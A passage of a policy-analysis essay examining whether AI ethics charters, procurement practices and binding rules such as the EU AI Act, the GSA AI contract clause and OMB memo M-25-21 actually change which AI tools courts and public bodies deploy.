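| Is the problem that the system should solve clearly defined? | "you should reconsider deploying this AI system" |
| Has anyone audited the data, model or results for bias? | The official should consider an audit before deployment |
| Can someone audit the source code? | The official should reconsider if the system is likely to make trials unfair |

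The strongest outcome on the form is advice to reconsider, and an official could reconsider briefly and still sign the contract. The CEPEJ recommends discussing the answers in a supervisory group, but it does not give that group the power to refuse a tool. The questionnaire therefore makes parts of the charter testable, but a poor result does not block deployment. It also does not specify what a bias audit should measure, so a court could truthfully report an audit of a risk score that has equal precision for two groups but very unequal false positive rates.

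### A trial on four low-risk tools

Four court systems tried the questionnaire in 2024. *Report on the First Use of the Self-Assessment Tool for AI Systems* (Quiniou, 2025) summarizes their answers.

| Country | What the tool does | What the answers revealed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | Assigns criminal cases | Earlier audits had found no bias |
| Spain | Converts speech to text | The tool can make mistakes, and users receive a warning and training |
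| Estonia | Transcribes hearings | Nobody had audited the model for bias, and it may understand some dialects less well |
| France | Removes identifying details from rulings before publication | The tool handled foreign place names less reliably than French ones, and staff corrected this |

Quiniou does not report that any court stopped or postponed its tool. All four tools were already in use or on their way into use, although the questionnaire is meant for an earlier stage. Their developers had also audited them to varying degrees.

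The French correction is the clearest change to a product. The old version could have exposed people living abroad more often than people living in France, so the problem fell under the charter's second principle. But the French court noted that its own departments had been asking much the same questions, so it would probably have fixed the tool without the charter. In Estonia, where the missing audit clearly fell short of the questionnaire's standards, the developers used richer training data to reduce the dialect problem.

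The trial was a weak test. *Reflections of the AIAB on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the CEPEJ's AI advisory board, acknowledges that the questionnaire was designed mainly for high-risk AI, while the trial used low-risk AI. Participants complained that some questions did not suit their tools. Quiniou had also helped write the questionnaire, so nobody independent judged how well it worked. The trial's most concrete result was a proposal to reword two questions.

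### More specific advice on generative AI

In December 2025 the CEPEJ adopted a more detailed text, *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025). Under the guidelines, courts should first identify a problem and turn to generative AI only if other solutions would be ineffective or inefficient. They should prefer customized tools to general-purpose products. If they use a commercial product, the contract should forbid the supplier from retraining its models on court data without express permission, require it to destroy data after a set period, and specify who is liable for a breach.

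The guidelines also set an order for introducing the technology. After training staff and setting up oversight, a court starts with administrative work, such as extracting names and dates from documents. It then moves to tasks such as hearing minutes and routine orders. Legal research and structured summaries come in a third phase. Draft decisions come at the end of that phase, and only in highly standardized procedures with settled precedents. To enter the third phase, a court needs good results from the earlier ones and a plan for going back. In cases that could cost someone their liberty, generative AI should provide only technical support.

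The CEPEJ's guidelines do not cover the Los Angeles court, but if it had followed them, it would have started with simpler tasks than tentative rulings and would probably have removed the criminal motions from the contract. The guidelines are therefore specific enough to change what a court buys, although no one checks whether courts follow them.

The guidelines' recommendation that courts employ "only interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making processes" is too strict to be useful. Taken literally, it probably excludes every large language model, the technology the guidelines are about. Buyers who have to ignore this recommendation may find it easier to ignore others.

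### What courts have deployed since

The CEPEJ keeps a public database of mostly European digital tools for the justice system. According to the CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026), the database lists 176 tools, 51 of them added in 2025. Of those 51, 33 are for decision support, a broad category that includes tools for summarizing texts and for calculating scales of sentences or compensation. One example is a German tool that processes applications for legal aid and prepares orders on costs. A Bulgarian model, listed under outcome prediction, also drafts judicial acts.

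According to the report, countries have no systematic way to collect data on what their AI tools achieve. AI is reportedly speeding up legal work, but the CEPEJ sees no evidence so far that it makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate. The CEPEJ also criticizes developing technology "for its own sake", without a clearly defined problem to solve.

The questionnaire should catch the fault described in that last criticism. Two and a half years after its adoption, either many courts were not using it, or they were answering "no" and going ahead anyway. However, the report does not give the number of tools with this fault, so the criticism is a general judgment by experts and does not measure how common the fault is.

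General-purpose assistants raise a similar doubt. One item on the questionnaire is whether developers trained the model only on official or certified data. Large commercial language models are clearly trained on other data too, and an official who cannot justify that data should reconsider using the model. Yet the CEPEJ added Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot to the database in 2025, partly because courts were officially providing such tools to their staff. Those courts may have had a good justification, but it seems more likely that few asked what data the models were trained on.

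In a CEPEJ survey in October 2025, 46% of 33 respondents from member states confirmed that their courts used generative AI. Among those, 74% reported off-the-shelf products and 52% customized ones, with some reporting both. The guidelines recommended customized tools two months later, so these figures are a baseline. If the share using off-the-shelf products stays the same for several years, the recommendation will have had little effect.

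The figures also omit what the CEPEJ calls "shadow AI", the unauthorized use of public AI tools inside the judiciary. Nobody buys or approves these tools on a court's behalf, so a questionnaire for buyers cannot measure their use.

### Why the database cannot show refusals

These numbers don't show whether the charter stopped anything, because the database records only tools that exist or that someone plans to build. Suppose courts in one country consider 12 tools and adopt 10, while courts in another consider 40, reject 30 because of the charter, and also adopt 10. Both countries would have 10 entries, even though the charter had a large effect in the second.

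The way the CEPEJ compiles the database adds to the problem, because tools do not have to comply with the charter to be included. Radu describes starting in 2023 with a questionnaire to national contacts, an open call on LinkedIn, and a search of websites and articles. She and later contributors have identified 238 tools, of which 62 remain unpublished, mainly because the information on them is incomplete. The CEPEJ publishes the entries as facts, without endorsing the tools.

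Comparisons between countries are little more reliable. Germany has 36 entries, Spain 30 and France three, but these counts don't show that French courts are the most restrained. The CEPEJ warns that some countries report the parts of a larger system separately, while in federal states similar tools may appear under different names. Growth in the number of entries is also hard to interpret, because a tool added in 2025 may have been in use for years.

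Entries could be more informative if they recorded what a court changed before deployment and why. The CEPEJ announced in January 2025 that entries would increasingly include risk categories and references to impact assessments. But the fields it described in June 2026 still covered only basics such as the tool's name, purpose, status and country. Even the promised fields would not cover tools that a court considered and rejected.

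### Two French tools that did not survive

In 2017 the French courts of appeal in Rennes and Douai tested Predictice, commercial software that estimated the likely outcome of a case from earlier rulings. The trial ended with the conclusion that the software added nothing of value to judges' work. This refusal came a year before the charter existed and probably influenced it, since Xavier Ronsin, who presided over the Rennes court, later helped write the study that accompanies the charter.

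The second tool was DataJust, a Ministry of Justice project to estimate compensation for bodily injuries from past rulings. The ministry abandoned it in January 2022, reportedly because making it reliable and free of bias would have taken too many resources. The charter covers both reliability and bias, so this case comes closer to showing that the charter affects what courts deploy. But even without the charter, the ministry would have had a good reason to drop a tool it could not get to work.

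These cases suggest that courts reject tools for ordinary professional reasons, mainly that the tools are not good enough. The charter might still help by giving an official who doubts a tool something to cite. Showing this would require a record of an official citing the charter and the decision changing as a result, and neither French case has one.

### The law behind the charter, and its delay

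Some of this will become mandatory for courts in the European Union. The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. Under Article 27, a court or ministry must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using such a system. The assessment must identify who the system may harm and how, and describe the arrangements for human oversight. The court or ministry must also report the result to a supervisory authority, whereas a court doesn't have to share its answers to the CEPEJ's questionnaire.

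These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation moved the date to December 2, 2027. The regulation was published on July 24, nine days before the original deadline, according to the law firm Cooley. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendment also clarifies the scope of a grace period for high-risk systems. Some tools may therefore be exempt from the full duties for longer. The Act's ban on certain crime prediction systems has applied since February 2025.

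Much depends on which court tools count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) includes several examples about courts.

| Tool | High-risk? |
| --- | --- |
| Drafts a judgment or its reasoning | Yes |
| Analyzes the facts of a case and suggests how precedents apply | Yes |
| Searches a case-law database by keyword | No |
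| Transcribes hearings | No, but this could change if a system also summarizes the key arguments |
| Assigns cases by judges' specialty and workload | No, but this could change if it also judges a matter such as jurisdiction |
| Pseudonymizes rulings | No |

A tool like the one in Los Angeles, which helps draft tentative rulings, would probably be high-risk. The CEPEJ's trial, the only one of the questionnaire, involved the kinds of tool in the last three rows, so it did not cover the uses for which European law will require the most care.

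Transcription is the most debatable exclusion. The European Commission accepts that errors in a transcript may affect fundamental rights, but reasons that a transcription tool does not interpret facts or law. On this reading, a court could install software that gets 15% of second-language witnesses' words wrong without doing the assessment. The charter's principles of quality and non-discrimination would still apply, so soft law covers a risk that the binding rules leave out.

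A vendor might also try to avoid the high-risk class by splitting a product into harmless-looking modules. Under the draft guidelines, if a system extracts facts, finds similar cases and suggests text for the decision, the European Commission would assess these functions together, because their combined outputs could influence the result. A system that only extracts and groups the facts could qualify for an exemption. If the final guidelines keep this classification, vendors will have a reason to sell courts less ambitious tools, which would change what courts deploy.

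### Brazil, England and Wales, and the United States

Brazil's National Council of Justice has more authority over courts than the CEPEJ does, since it oversees their administration and can discipline judges. Its Resolution 615 of March 2025 prohibits courts from using AI to predict from people's traits or behavior whether they will reoffend, if the prediction would serve as a ground for a judicial decision. A Brazilian court could not use a tool like COMPAS for that purpose, so it would not need to choose between measures of fairness. The resolution also requires impact assessments for high-risk tools.

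Of the court texts outside Europe, this one looks the most capable of stopping a purchase. It is less clear whether it has stopped one, since a ban changes nothing if no court wanted the banned tool. An earlier Brazilian resolution, from 2020, did not prevent mistakes by individuals. In 2023 a federal judge signed a ruling that cited precedents invented by ChatGPT, and the council, which had the power to act on the error, opened an investigation.

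The 2023 judicial guidance for England and Wales warns judges about invented cases and about putting confidential information into public chatbots, but it does not govern what the court service buys. In April 2025 the courts gave judges access to Microsoft Copilot and updated the guidance at about the same time, according to a headline that the CEPEJ cites. The judiciary seems to have adapted the guidance to the deployment. It revised the guidance again later that year, and *Judicial AI Guidance Update Shows Caution Still Prevails* (Savill, Vandercruyssen and Evans, 2025) calls that revision another step in the courts' "cautious engagement".

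Interim guidance issued to US federal courts in July 2025 permits the use of AI, tells users to verify the results, and encourages each court to set its own policy. That same month, two federal judges withdrew orders that contained serious errors. They later explained in letters to Senator Charles Grassley that staff had used AI to help draft the orders. In Mississippi, a law clerk of Judge Henry Wingate had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. In New Jersey, an intern of Judge Julien Neals had used ChatGPT, although the judge's own policy prohibited it.

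In the New Jersey case, the error clearly occurred despite a rule, and the rule was a flat ban, so vagueness cannot explain the error. Neals had communicated the ban only by word of mouth, and put it in writing after the error. Wingate required a second review of drafts and had staff attach printed copies of cited cases. These checks could catch an invented case even if the person who drafted the order had not followed the policy.

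### The defense that charters are for judges

It may be unfair to evaluate these texts by what courts buy, because many of them mainly advise judges on how to use AI without surrendering their judgment. A judge who follows that advice can use a mediocre tool safely. California's Standard 10.80 and the English guidance are both of this kind. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* reports that UNESCO's December 2025 guidelines include separate recommendations for individual judges and for judicial organizations. Shadow AI strengthens the argument, because only a rule about conduct can apply to a judge who uses a free chatbot at home.

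Some judges appear to take such advice seriously. In 2025 Christopher McNall, a judge in an English tax tribunal, disclosed in a decision that he had used Copilot to summarize documents, although the guidance does not generally require judges to disclose such use. He explained that the case suited it because he was deciding a procedural matter on paper and did not have to assess anyone's honesty. He also checked the summaries himself. But a judge who explains his use this carefully might have been just as careful without the guidance, and judges who ignore the guidance are unlikely to disclose that.

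The defense fits the European charter less well. The CEPEJ addressed the charter to developers and public bodies as well as judges, and wrote the questionnaire for the people who acquire and build software. The charter's advice to judges also depends on what software those people choose to buy or build. The CEPEJ wanted judges to be able to review the decisions and data behind an AI system's result, and to depart from that result. Judges can review that material only if the product shows its sources. Otherwise, they can trust or reject the result but cannot check it.

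Some rules of conduct can instead become features of the software. The CEPEJ's advisory board suggests that the judge first set out the essential points of the decision and the system then write the text around them. It proposes that the system not respond if the judge skips the first step. A judge in a hurry could then no longer ask for a finished ruling and adopt its reasoning. But the feature would exist only if someone wrote it into the specification before the court signed the contract.

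## Whether principles survive public procurement

Public bodies buy much of their software from outside suppliers through a formal process called procurement. A principle can affect what they buy only if someone puts it into that process. Few local governments can avoid procurement by building their own tools. Five of the seven American cities studied in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* had no capacity to develop AI, and all seven bought it under the same rules they used for pencils and school buses.

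### Following fairness through a purchase

Suppose a city has adopted the principle that AI should treat all residents fairly, and one of its departments wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions. Accounts that researchers collected from city employees between December 2023 and June 2024 suggest that the city could stop applying the principle at any of the six steps from identifying the need to using the chatbot.

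The department first has to describe what it needs, and employees often learned what AI could do from a sales demonstration. When one team bought a chatbot service, it never considered that the chatbot might give residents wrong information, and risks from inaccuracy were "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. A team that doesn't expect errors won't ask whether some groups of residents will get more of them than others.

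Cost was central to many decisions, and one procurement specialist described her colleagues as "stewards of residents' tax money". A manager can easily compare two prices but has no similar figure for fairness. A low price can also hide a problem. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that lacked proper consent for collecting data, so its maker could have used residents' information to improve its models.

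If the city chooses a full competition, its evaluators score the bids. The usual criteria for software are security, ease of use, ease of setup and compatibility with existing systems. These criteria suit ordinary programs, which buyers assume will do what the programmers intended. Evaluators have not typically asked whether an AI system works at all, or whether it would work as well on the city's residents as on the vendor's test data.

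The few cities that asked about privacy tended to have a privacy program or a surveillance ordinance already. One employee said her organization's "privacy lens" led her to ask vendors how they had chosen their training data and whether people had consented. Employees in cities without such policies were more positive about AI for policing. Seven cities are too few to separate the effect of a policy from the attitudes that produced it. Still, older local rules with staff to apply them seem to have influenced the questions more than general AI principles did.

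Vendors do not always answer questions about fairness. Three employees said vendors had refused to report accuracy separately for different groups, such as demographic groups. Employees who did receive figures often couldn't interpret them. A privacy specialist whose department asked vendors for a standard measure of accuracy wondered, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" She wanted someone to set thresholds, but the projects that help cities buy AI deliberately leave that to each city.

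The cities' contract templates set minimum rules for data security and gave the city ownership of the data. Bias came up in negotiations over who would pay for a lawsuit. A vendor's promise to cover the city's costs might encourage the vendor to test its product, but it doesn't directly help a resident who gets a wrong answer. Cities often sign before their staff can try the product, so negotiators are writing terms for problems they haven't seen. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

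A city gets another chance to apply its principles when it configures the software, provided that the vendor allows changes. Some vendors refused to let cities turn off new AI features or keep their data out of training. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. It is harder to drop software that the whole city depends on, and six employees described struggling to disable AI features in such products.

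Somebody has to check how the system performs once staff are using it. The vendor of a gunshot detection system gave one city neither performance results nor advice on measuring them, so employees had to "develop their own metrics". Other cities did not check, and seven of the 19 employees thought that monitoring was the vendor's job. Vendors have little reason to report bad results. The chatbot in the example could treat residents unfairly for years without breaching the contract.

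### Purchases that skip the steps

Even this flawed process covers only some purchases. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* concludes that cities acquire most of their AI by other routes, such as purchasing cards, free subscriptions, donations and "piggyback" contracts borrowed from another government. "Most" is a judgment based on interviews, since the study did not count purchases. But the routes themselves are well documented, and scorecards and contract templates have no effect on tools acquired through them.

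The New Orleans police used predictive policing software from Palantir to decide where to send officers, and the public learned of it only in 2018. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) explains that Palantir had donated the software, so the deal did not trigger the city's usual checks, including debate and approval by the city council. Key officials and council members did not know about the arrangement.

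A procurement director told the city researchers that they "triage risk" by treating the most expensive projects as the riskiest. Cost thresholds make sense for buses, since a cheap purchase can waste only a little money, but they fail for software that costs nothing and influences where the police go.

Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review to close this gap. Employees request a review through a form or ticket, and it can also cover free and cheap tools. Reviewers assess the risks and may ask the vendor for changes or require monitoring of a high-risk system. One city built its review into an online system that purchases already had to go through, and an employee there was "pretty confident" of catching any AI. In more decentralized cities, IT staff often heard of a tool only after a department had bought it.

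### What suppliers disclose when buyers ask

Buyers can try to get the information they lack by asking every supplier the same questions. The GovAI Coalition, a network of American state and local governments unrelated to the research center GovAI, publishes a form called the AI FactSheet. Its 23 open-ended questions cover a product's purpose, training data, performance, limits and governance. More than 300 public organizations have used it.

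In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed sheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two researchers scored each sheet from 1 to 3 on several subjects, using a published scale for transparency in public-sector AI. Vendors did best at describing what their product was for and where it should not be used, and 16 of the 39 sheets received the top score on that subject.

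On training data, 22 of the 39 sheets received the lowest score. One vendor wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images", without saying what they showed. Another ten sheets received the middle score, usually because they named a type of data, such as public government web pages, without explaining where it came from or whom it represented.

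Reporting on performance was no better. Twenty-one sheets contained no results, though 18 of those named a measure, such as word error rate. Vendors that did give numbers often didn't describe the test. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which a buyer cannot interpret without knowing the questions. Another answered the question about performance by promising that its product would cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent. No vendor used a public dataset that would allow comparison with a competitor.

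Suppliers had several reasons to disclose so little.

- The coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable registry, so many vendors treated the form as an advertisement. Some buyers encouraged this. A finance specialist in a small city said, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know how the product solved a problem.
- Vendors expected competitors to read their answers. Even a sheet sent privately to a city might come out through a public records request, and one vendor described the company's methods as "our edge".
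- Many vendors build on models from companies such as OpenAI and do not know what data those models learned from. A city could insist on an answer and still not get one.
- Nobody penalized a poor answer. The coalition's own review mainly checked whether a sheet was complete, and left each government to judge whether it was accurate.

Kuehnert and colleagues still think the sheets are useful for starting a conversation. If a vendor writes that it controls bias through "a mandatory human review process", a buyer can ask who reviews what, and how often they change a result. One privacy specialist said a vendor had answered more openly because it felt safe in the relationship and knew the questions weren't a "gotcha". The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on the sheets alone, and suggest adding independent audits, trial runs, and exchanges between governments that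 have bought the same product.

This seems right about what the form can do, but a conversation helps only if it happens before the buyer signs and someone writes the answers into the contract. A buyer who promises not to hold a weak answer against a vendor also gives up a reason to reject the product. The researchers volunteered in the coalition during the study, which gave them unusual access and may have made them more sympathetic to its form, though their scores were still harsh.

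### Buying under pressure in British councils

Councils in the United Kingdom have more national guidance than American cities, but much of it consists of principles. A 2023 government white paper set out five, including fairness and transparency, and the government's 2025 AI playbook has ten. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews conducted between June and August 2025 with 17 people, including council staff, policymakers, practitioners and people from charities and other non-profits. The study paid particular attention to services for children with special educational needs and disabilities.

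According to Lyu and colleagues, councils adopted AI because they were anxious about falling behind, without properly assessing the evidence. Council discussions rarely covered error rates, complaints or differences between groups. Managers did want proof of savings, because "we can't be seen to be spending public money for the sake of it", but most of the claimed benefits were staff hours saved, which never led to budget cuts. So the councils had trouble showing that the tools were worth their price, even though this is the test public buyers know best.

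Councils also had little bargaining power. One participant described the market as "a very small number of specialist providers" that wanted to add their own AI and charge for it. Another said councils were "at the mercy of vendors" when they asked for changes. Microsoft has won contracts worth more than £1 billion since 2018, nearly three times as much as Palantir, the next largest supplier.

Staff meanwhile used tools that nobody had bought. One participant said the council had well over a thousand ChatGPT users a month, and others had seen sensitive case notes pasted into public chatbots. Written policies often existed, but one participant called theirs "long winded full of IT jargon" and "buried somewhere". In one case, a social worker asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarize an assessment, and the summary described something completely different. If she hadn't read it and noticed the error,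 a client might have received the wrong care plan.

The study relies on short interviews with people the researchers mostly found through professional contacts, and it did not follow any purchase from start to finish. Its findings still resemble those from the American cities, despite the different legal system. Some participants proposed that councils build tools together or work with universities, which would reduce their dependence on vendors. But the councils with the weakest bargaining position are probably the least able to do this.

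### Writing a principle into a tender

A buyer with enough expertise can demand more in the tender, the document that invites suppliers to bid. In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) observe that the supplier decides how employees will work with an AI system if the tender does not describe it. They propose five types of requirement: explanations for users, human control, users' skills and workload, records for audits, and limits on how the system may change over time.

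A public buyer can apply a principle by setting a minimum standard that every bid must meet, giving extra points to suppliers who meet the principle well, or testing the product against it before accepting delivery. For a system that handles citizens' cases, for example, a clause might require that an employee can override every recommendation and that the system records both the recommendation and the final decision.

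The second half of that clause is easy to overlook and may matter more. Abbasi and colleagues warn that a control can be "technically present but practically unusable" if the interface is poor or employees are short of time. An inspector can't tell whether an override button is usable in practice just by seeing that it exists. But if the records show that employees overrode 3 recommendations in 10,000 cases, either the system is very good or employees are approving whatever it suggests, and a manager can find out which by having someone recheck a sample.

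The proposal combines ideas from earlier literature and does not draw on any actual tenders, so nobody yet knows whether buyers would use the list or how suppliers would respond. Vendors in the American cities refused much simpler requests, which gives some reason for doubt. However, a supplier that wants the contract can hardly refuse a minimum requirement in a competitive tender, whereas it can ignore a question on a voluntary form. The approach would work best where several suppliers are competing, a condition British councils said they lacked.

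### How a federal clause lost most of its principles

The US General Services Administration (GSA) sets up contracts that federal agencies use to buy goods and services. It spent much of 2026 writing an AI clause for these contracts. A July 2025 executive order had directed agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and GSA tried to turn those principles into contract terms.

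The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contained two principles. An AI system had to be truthful when users asked for facts. It also had to be "a neutral, nonpartisan tool" that did not favor "ideological dogmas", with diversity, equity and inclusion given as the example. Contractors had to make "commercial efforts" to ensure this. If an agency ended a contract over a breach of the principles, the contractor would have to pay the reasonable costs of shutting the system down.

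Most AI charters have no such consequence. But the draft did not define neutrality, and it let the government test systems against its own benchmarks without disclosing them. A contractor could therefore have lost a contract for failing a hidden test of neutrality, whose meaning is politically disputed.

The same draft had much more specific rules about data. The government would own everything its employees typed into the system and everything the system produced. Contractors would not be allowed to use that material to train models for anyone else. They would have to keep it separate from other customers' data, log and justify any human access, delete it when the contract ended, and certify the deletion in writing. A contractor can turn most of these rules into settings and procedures, and an auditor can check them.

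GSA published a revised draft in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the draft capped the shutdown costs and gave contractors written notice and a chance to fix a problem before losing the contract. A summary by PubKGroup shows that the data rules stayed, including the ban on training. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed several changes but wanted the clause narrowed further.

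Companies and civil liberties groups still objected to the principles. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections to the draft, which concerned the "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Four civil liberties and civil rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, listed the principles among their main concerns in a joint letter.

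The final clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, 2026. In *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, Will (2026) describes what happened to the clause's main parts.

| Subject | First draft | Final clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual answers | The system must be truthful | The contractor makes "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritize accuracy and objectivity |
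| Political neutrality | The system must be nonpartisan, and the contractor must not build in partisan judgments | No such duty, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Suspension by the government | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Shutdown costs after termination for cause | All reasonable costs, if the contractor broke the principles | At most 25% of the value of the affected order |
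| A change that makes bias materially worse | The contractor tells the government within seven days | The same |

On an order worth $2 million, the contractor would now owe at most $500,000 in shutdown costs. GSA weakened the principles but strengthened the government's right to suspend a model at any time, which is probably its strongest remaining power. An official can use that right without first proving that the model was biased or settling what the principles mean.

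Data protections became more precise over the same period. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, had proposed a three-part test for information that the government creates merely by using an AI system. Its three criteria were whether the information is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone could infer this from many records even if no single record reveals it. GSA put a very similar definition into the final clause. A log of which office asked about which topics could qualify, even if every entry looked harmless.

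Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that Tillipman's reaction was "Hallelujah" when the term "unbiased AI principles" mostly disappeared. She thought the change reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expected far fewer harmful effects from the shorter version, but warned that an official with a political agenda could still interpret "reasonable efforts" broadly and pressure a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, saw many improvements but also several rules that might still keep companies out of the market.

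While critics of AI charters usually complain that vague principles let a buyer approve anything, McSherry and Anex-Ries feared that a vague principle backed by a penalty would let the government reject anything. This may explain why companies and civil liberties groups ended up on the same side, since people have little reason to fight a vague principle until someone can lose a contract over it.

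GSA's clause no longer lists the "unbiased AI principles," but it still requires contractors to provide documents and testing methods related to them on request. Contractors will presumably look for the definition in the executive order, which still applies to the agencies.

The clause can also override an AI company's own principles. The first draft would have given the government a license to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing a request because of the contractor's policies. Crowell & Moring report that GSA pulled back from that broad license in June. But *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a 2026 alert by the law firm Wiley, notes that the final clause still takes precedence over a contractor's conflicting policies and terms of service. Principles that a model developer has written into its customer terms therefore give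 way where they conflict with the clause.

Contractors must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause is too new to know how often contractors will report violations or whether agencies will use their right to suspend. GSA issued it as a temporary departure from its usual regulations and still plans a formal rulemaking, so the wording could change again.

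### European model clauses and the IEEE standard

Other public buyers can start from ready-made contract terms. The best-known European example is a set of model contractual clauses for AI. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated them in March 2025. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest, and both follow the structure of the EU's AI Act. The full version requires the supplier to manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and reach agreed levels of accuracy.

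The clauses leave the buyer and the supplier to set those levels in an annex. They also leave liability, payment and acceptance to the rest of the contract, so a city that attached them to a weak contract could have a long list of duties and little means of enforcing them. Public bodies are also free to ignore or change the clauses. A similar addendum from the GovAI Coalition requires vendors to plan for AI incidents, fix them, and let the government audit performance, but most of the American cities planned to adopt only the items they considered most important.

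IEEE 3119-2025, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, deals with the buyer's conduct more than the supplier's. It sets out a process for buying AI, from defining the problem and evaluating vendors and their products to negotiating and monitoring the contract. The team that bought a chatbot without discussing wrong answers might have benefited more from this process than from any contract template, because a team has to recognize a risk before it can write a term about it. But a supplier cannot breach a standard that only guides the buyer, so the buyer still has to put whatever it learns into the contract.

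The three texts would help the city in the example at different points. The IEEE process would prompt staff to ask about errors before seeing a demonstration. The European clauses would commit the supplier to an accuracy level the city had chosen. A version of the GSA clause would protect the city's data and let the city switch off the chatbot. None of them would set the largest acceptable difference between groups of residents.

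### Which principles become enforceable terms

Principles about data are the easiest to turn into contract terms. Whether a supplier trained a model on the city's records is a yes-or-no question, and the supplier controls the outcome. Principles that require an action by a deadline also work well, which is why so many contracts require suppliers to report incidents.

| Principle | A term that a buyer could enforce | What remains difficult |
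| --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy | No training on the buyer's data, and deletion when the contract ends | Checking the companies that supply the supplier |
| Accountability | Logs of each recommendation and decision, and notice of incidents within 72 hours | Relying on the supplier to report itself |
| Human oversight | An override for every recommendation | Making sure that employees have time to use it |
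| Accuracy | A maximum error rate on the buyer's own test | Choosing the rate and paying for the test |
| Fairness | A maximum difference in error rates between groups | Choosing the measure and getting results for each group |
| Political neutrality or benefit to society | No term with an agreed test | Agreeing on what would count as a breach |

Precision explains much of this pattern, but probably not all of it. A limit on the difference between groups can be as exact as a 72-hour deadline. Yet the terms employees described from their cities' own templates concerned security and data ownership, and all seven cities had created these templates to "protect the interests of the city". A city suffers directly when a supplier leaks or exploits its data, but when a chatbot serves some residents badly, the harm falls on people who did not sign the contract and usually cannot enforce it. The contract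 covers their interests only if an official adds terms to protect them, and that official may have to accept a higher price or a later start.

The GSA clause fits this explanation. Its strongest duties protect information about the government, while its main protection against bias is a notice when a change makes bias materially worse. Neither side can show that bias increased if the supplier didn't measure it before the change, and the many empty answers on the FactSheets suggest that suppliers often haven't measured it.

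A buyer must also be able to withstand a breakdown in its relationship with the supplier. An official with authority over a purchase can fairly easily reject a product that the city does not yet use, but after a few years of dependence, even a well-drafted right to cancel may go unused. A council that gets its email, documents and AI assistant from a single supplier will think hard before cancelling over an error rate.

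## Whether mandatory rules change deployments or only paperwork

The buyer of an AI system can choose not to enforce its own contract, but a law or a government-wide order is supposed to limit that choice. In the United States, federal agencies had until April 3, 2026 to bring their riskiest AI uses up to minimum practices or stop them. Some agencies switched tools off, while others relabeled a tool or filled in a form and kept using it.

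### How a legal duty turns into theater

Two older lines of research explain how compliance theater, or paperwork that leaves the deployment unchanged, can arise without anyone openly breaking the law.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which banned discrimination at work but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers created visible structures such as written policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which lawyers and personnel managers spread from company to company. Over time, judges came to treat these structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked, so employers ended up defining what the law required of them.

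Michael Power, an accounting scholar, described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can rarely inspect all of an organization's work, so they inspect its controls. They check that a procedure exists and that someone signed the form. Organizations respond by getting better at producing evidence for auditors, but their work may not improve.

Edelman's account suggests that agencies will interpret the vaguest term in an AI rule in whatever way lets them carry on as before. Power's suggests a different failure, in which agencies complete their forms but reveal little about how well their systems perform.

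### What agencies had to do by April 3, 2026

The federal rule is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. Its strictest part covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies had a year to adopt seven practices for such AI.

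1. Test the system before deployment in a way that reflects real-world use, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.
2. Complete an impact assessment of the system's purpose, data, costs and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews it, and an official signs to accept the risk.
3. Monitor the system for poor performance and harm.
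4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

If a high-impact use doesn't meet the memo's requirements, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". Few AI principles are backed by such a default. However, the memo sets no performance threshold. An agency has to test a transcription tool, for example, but no particular error rate requires it to reject the tool.

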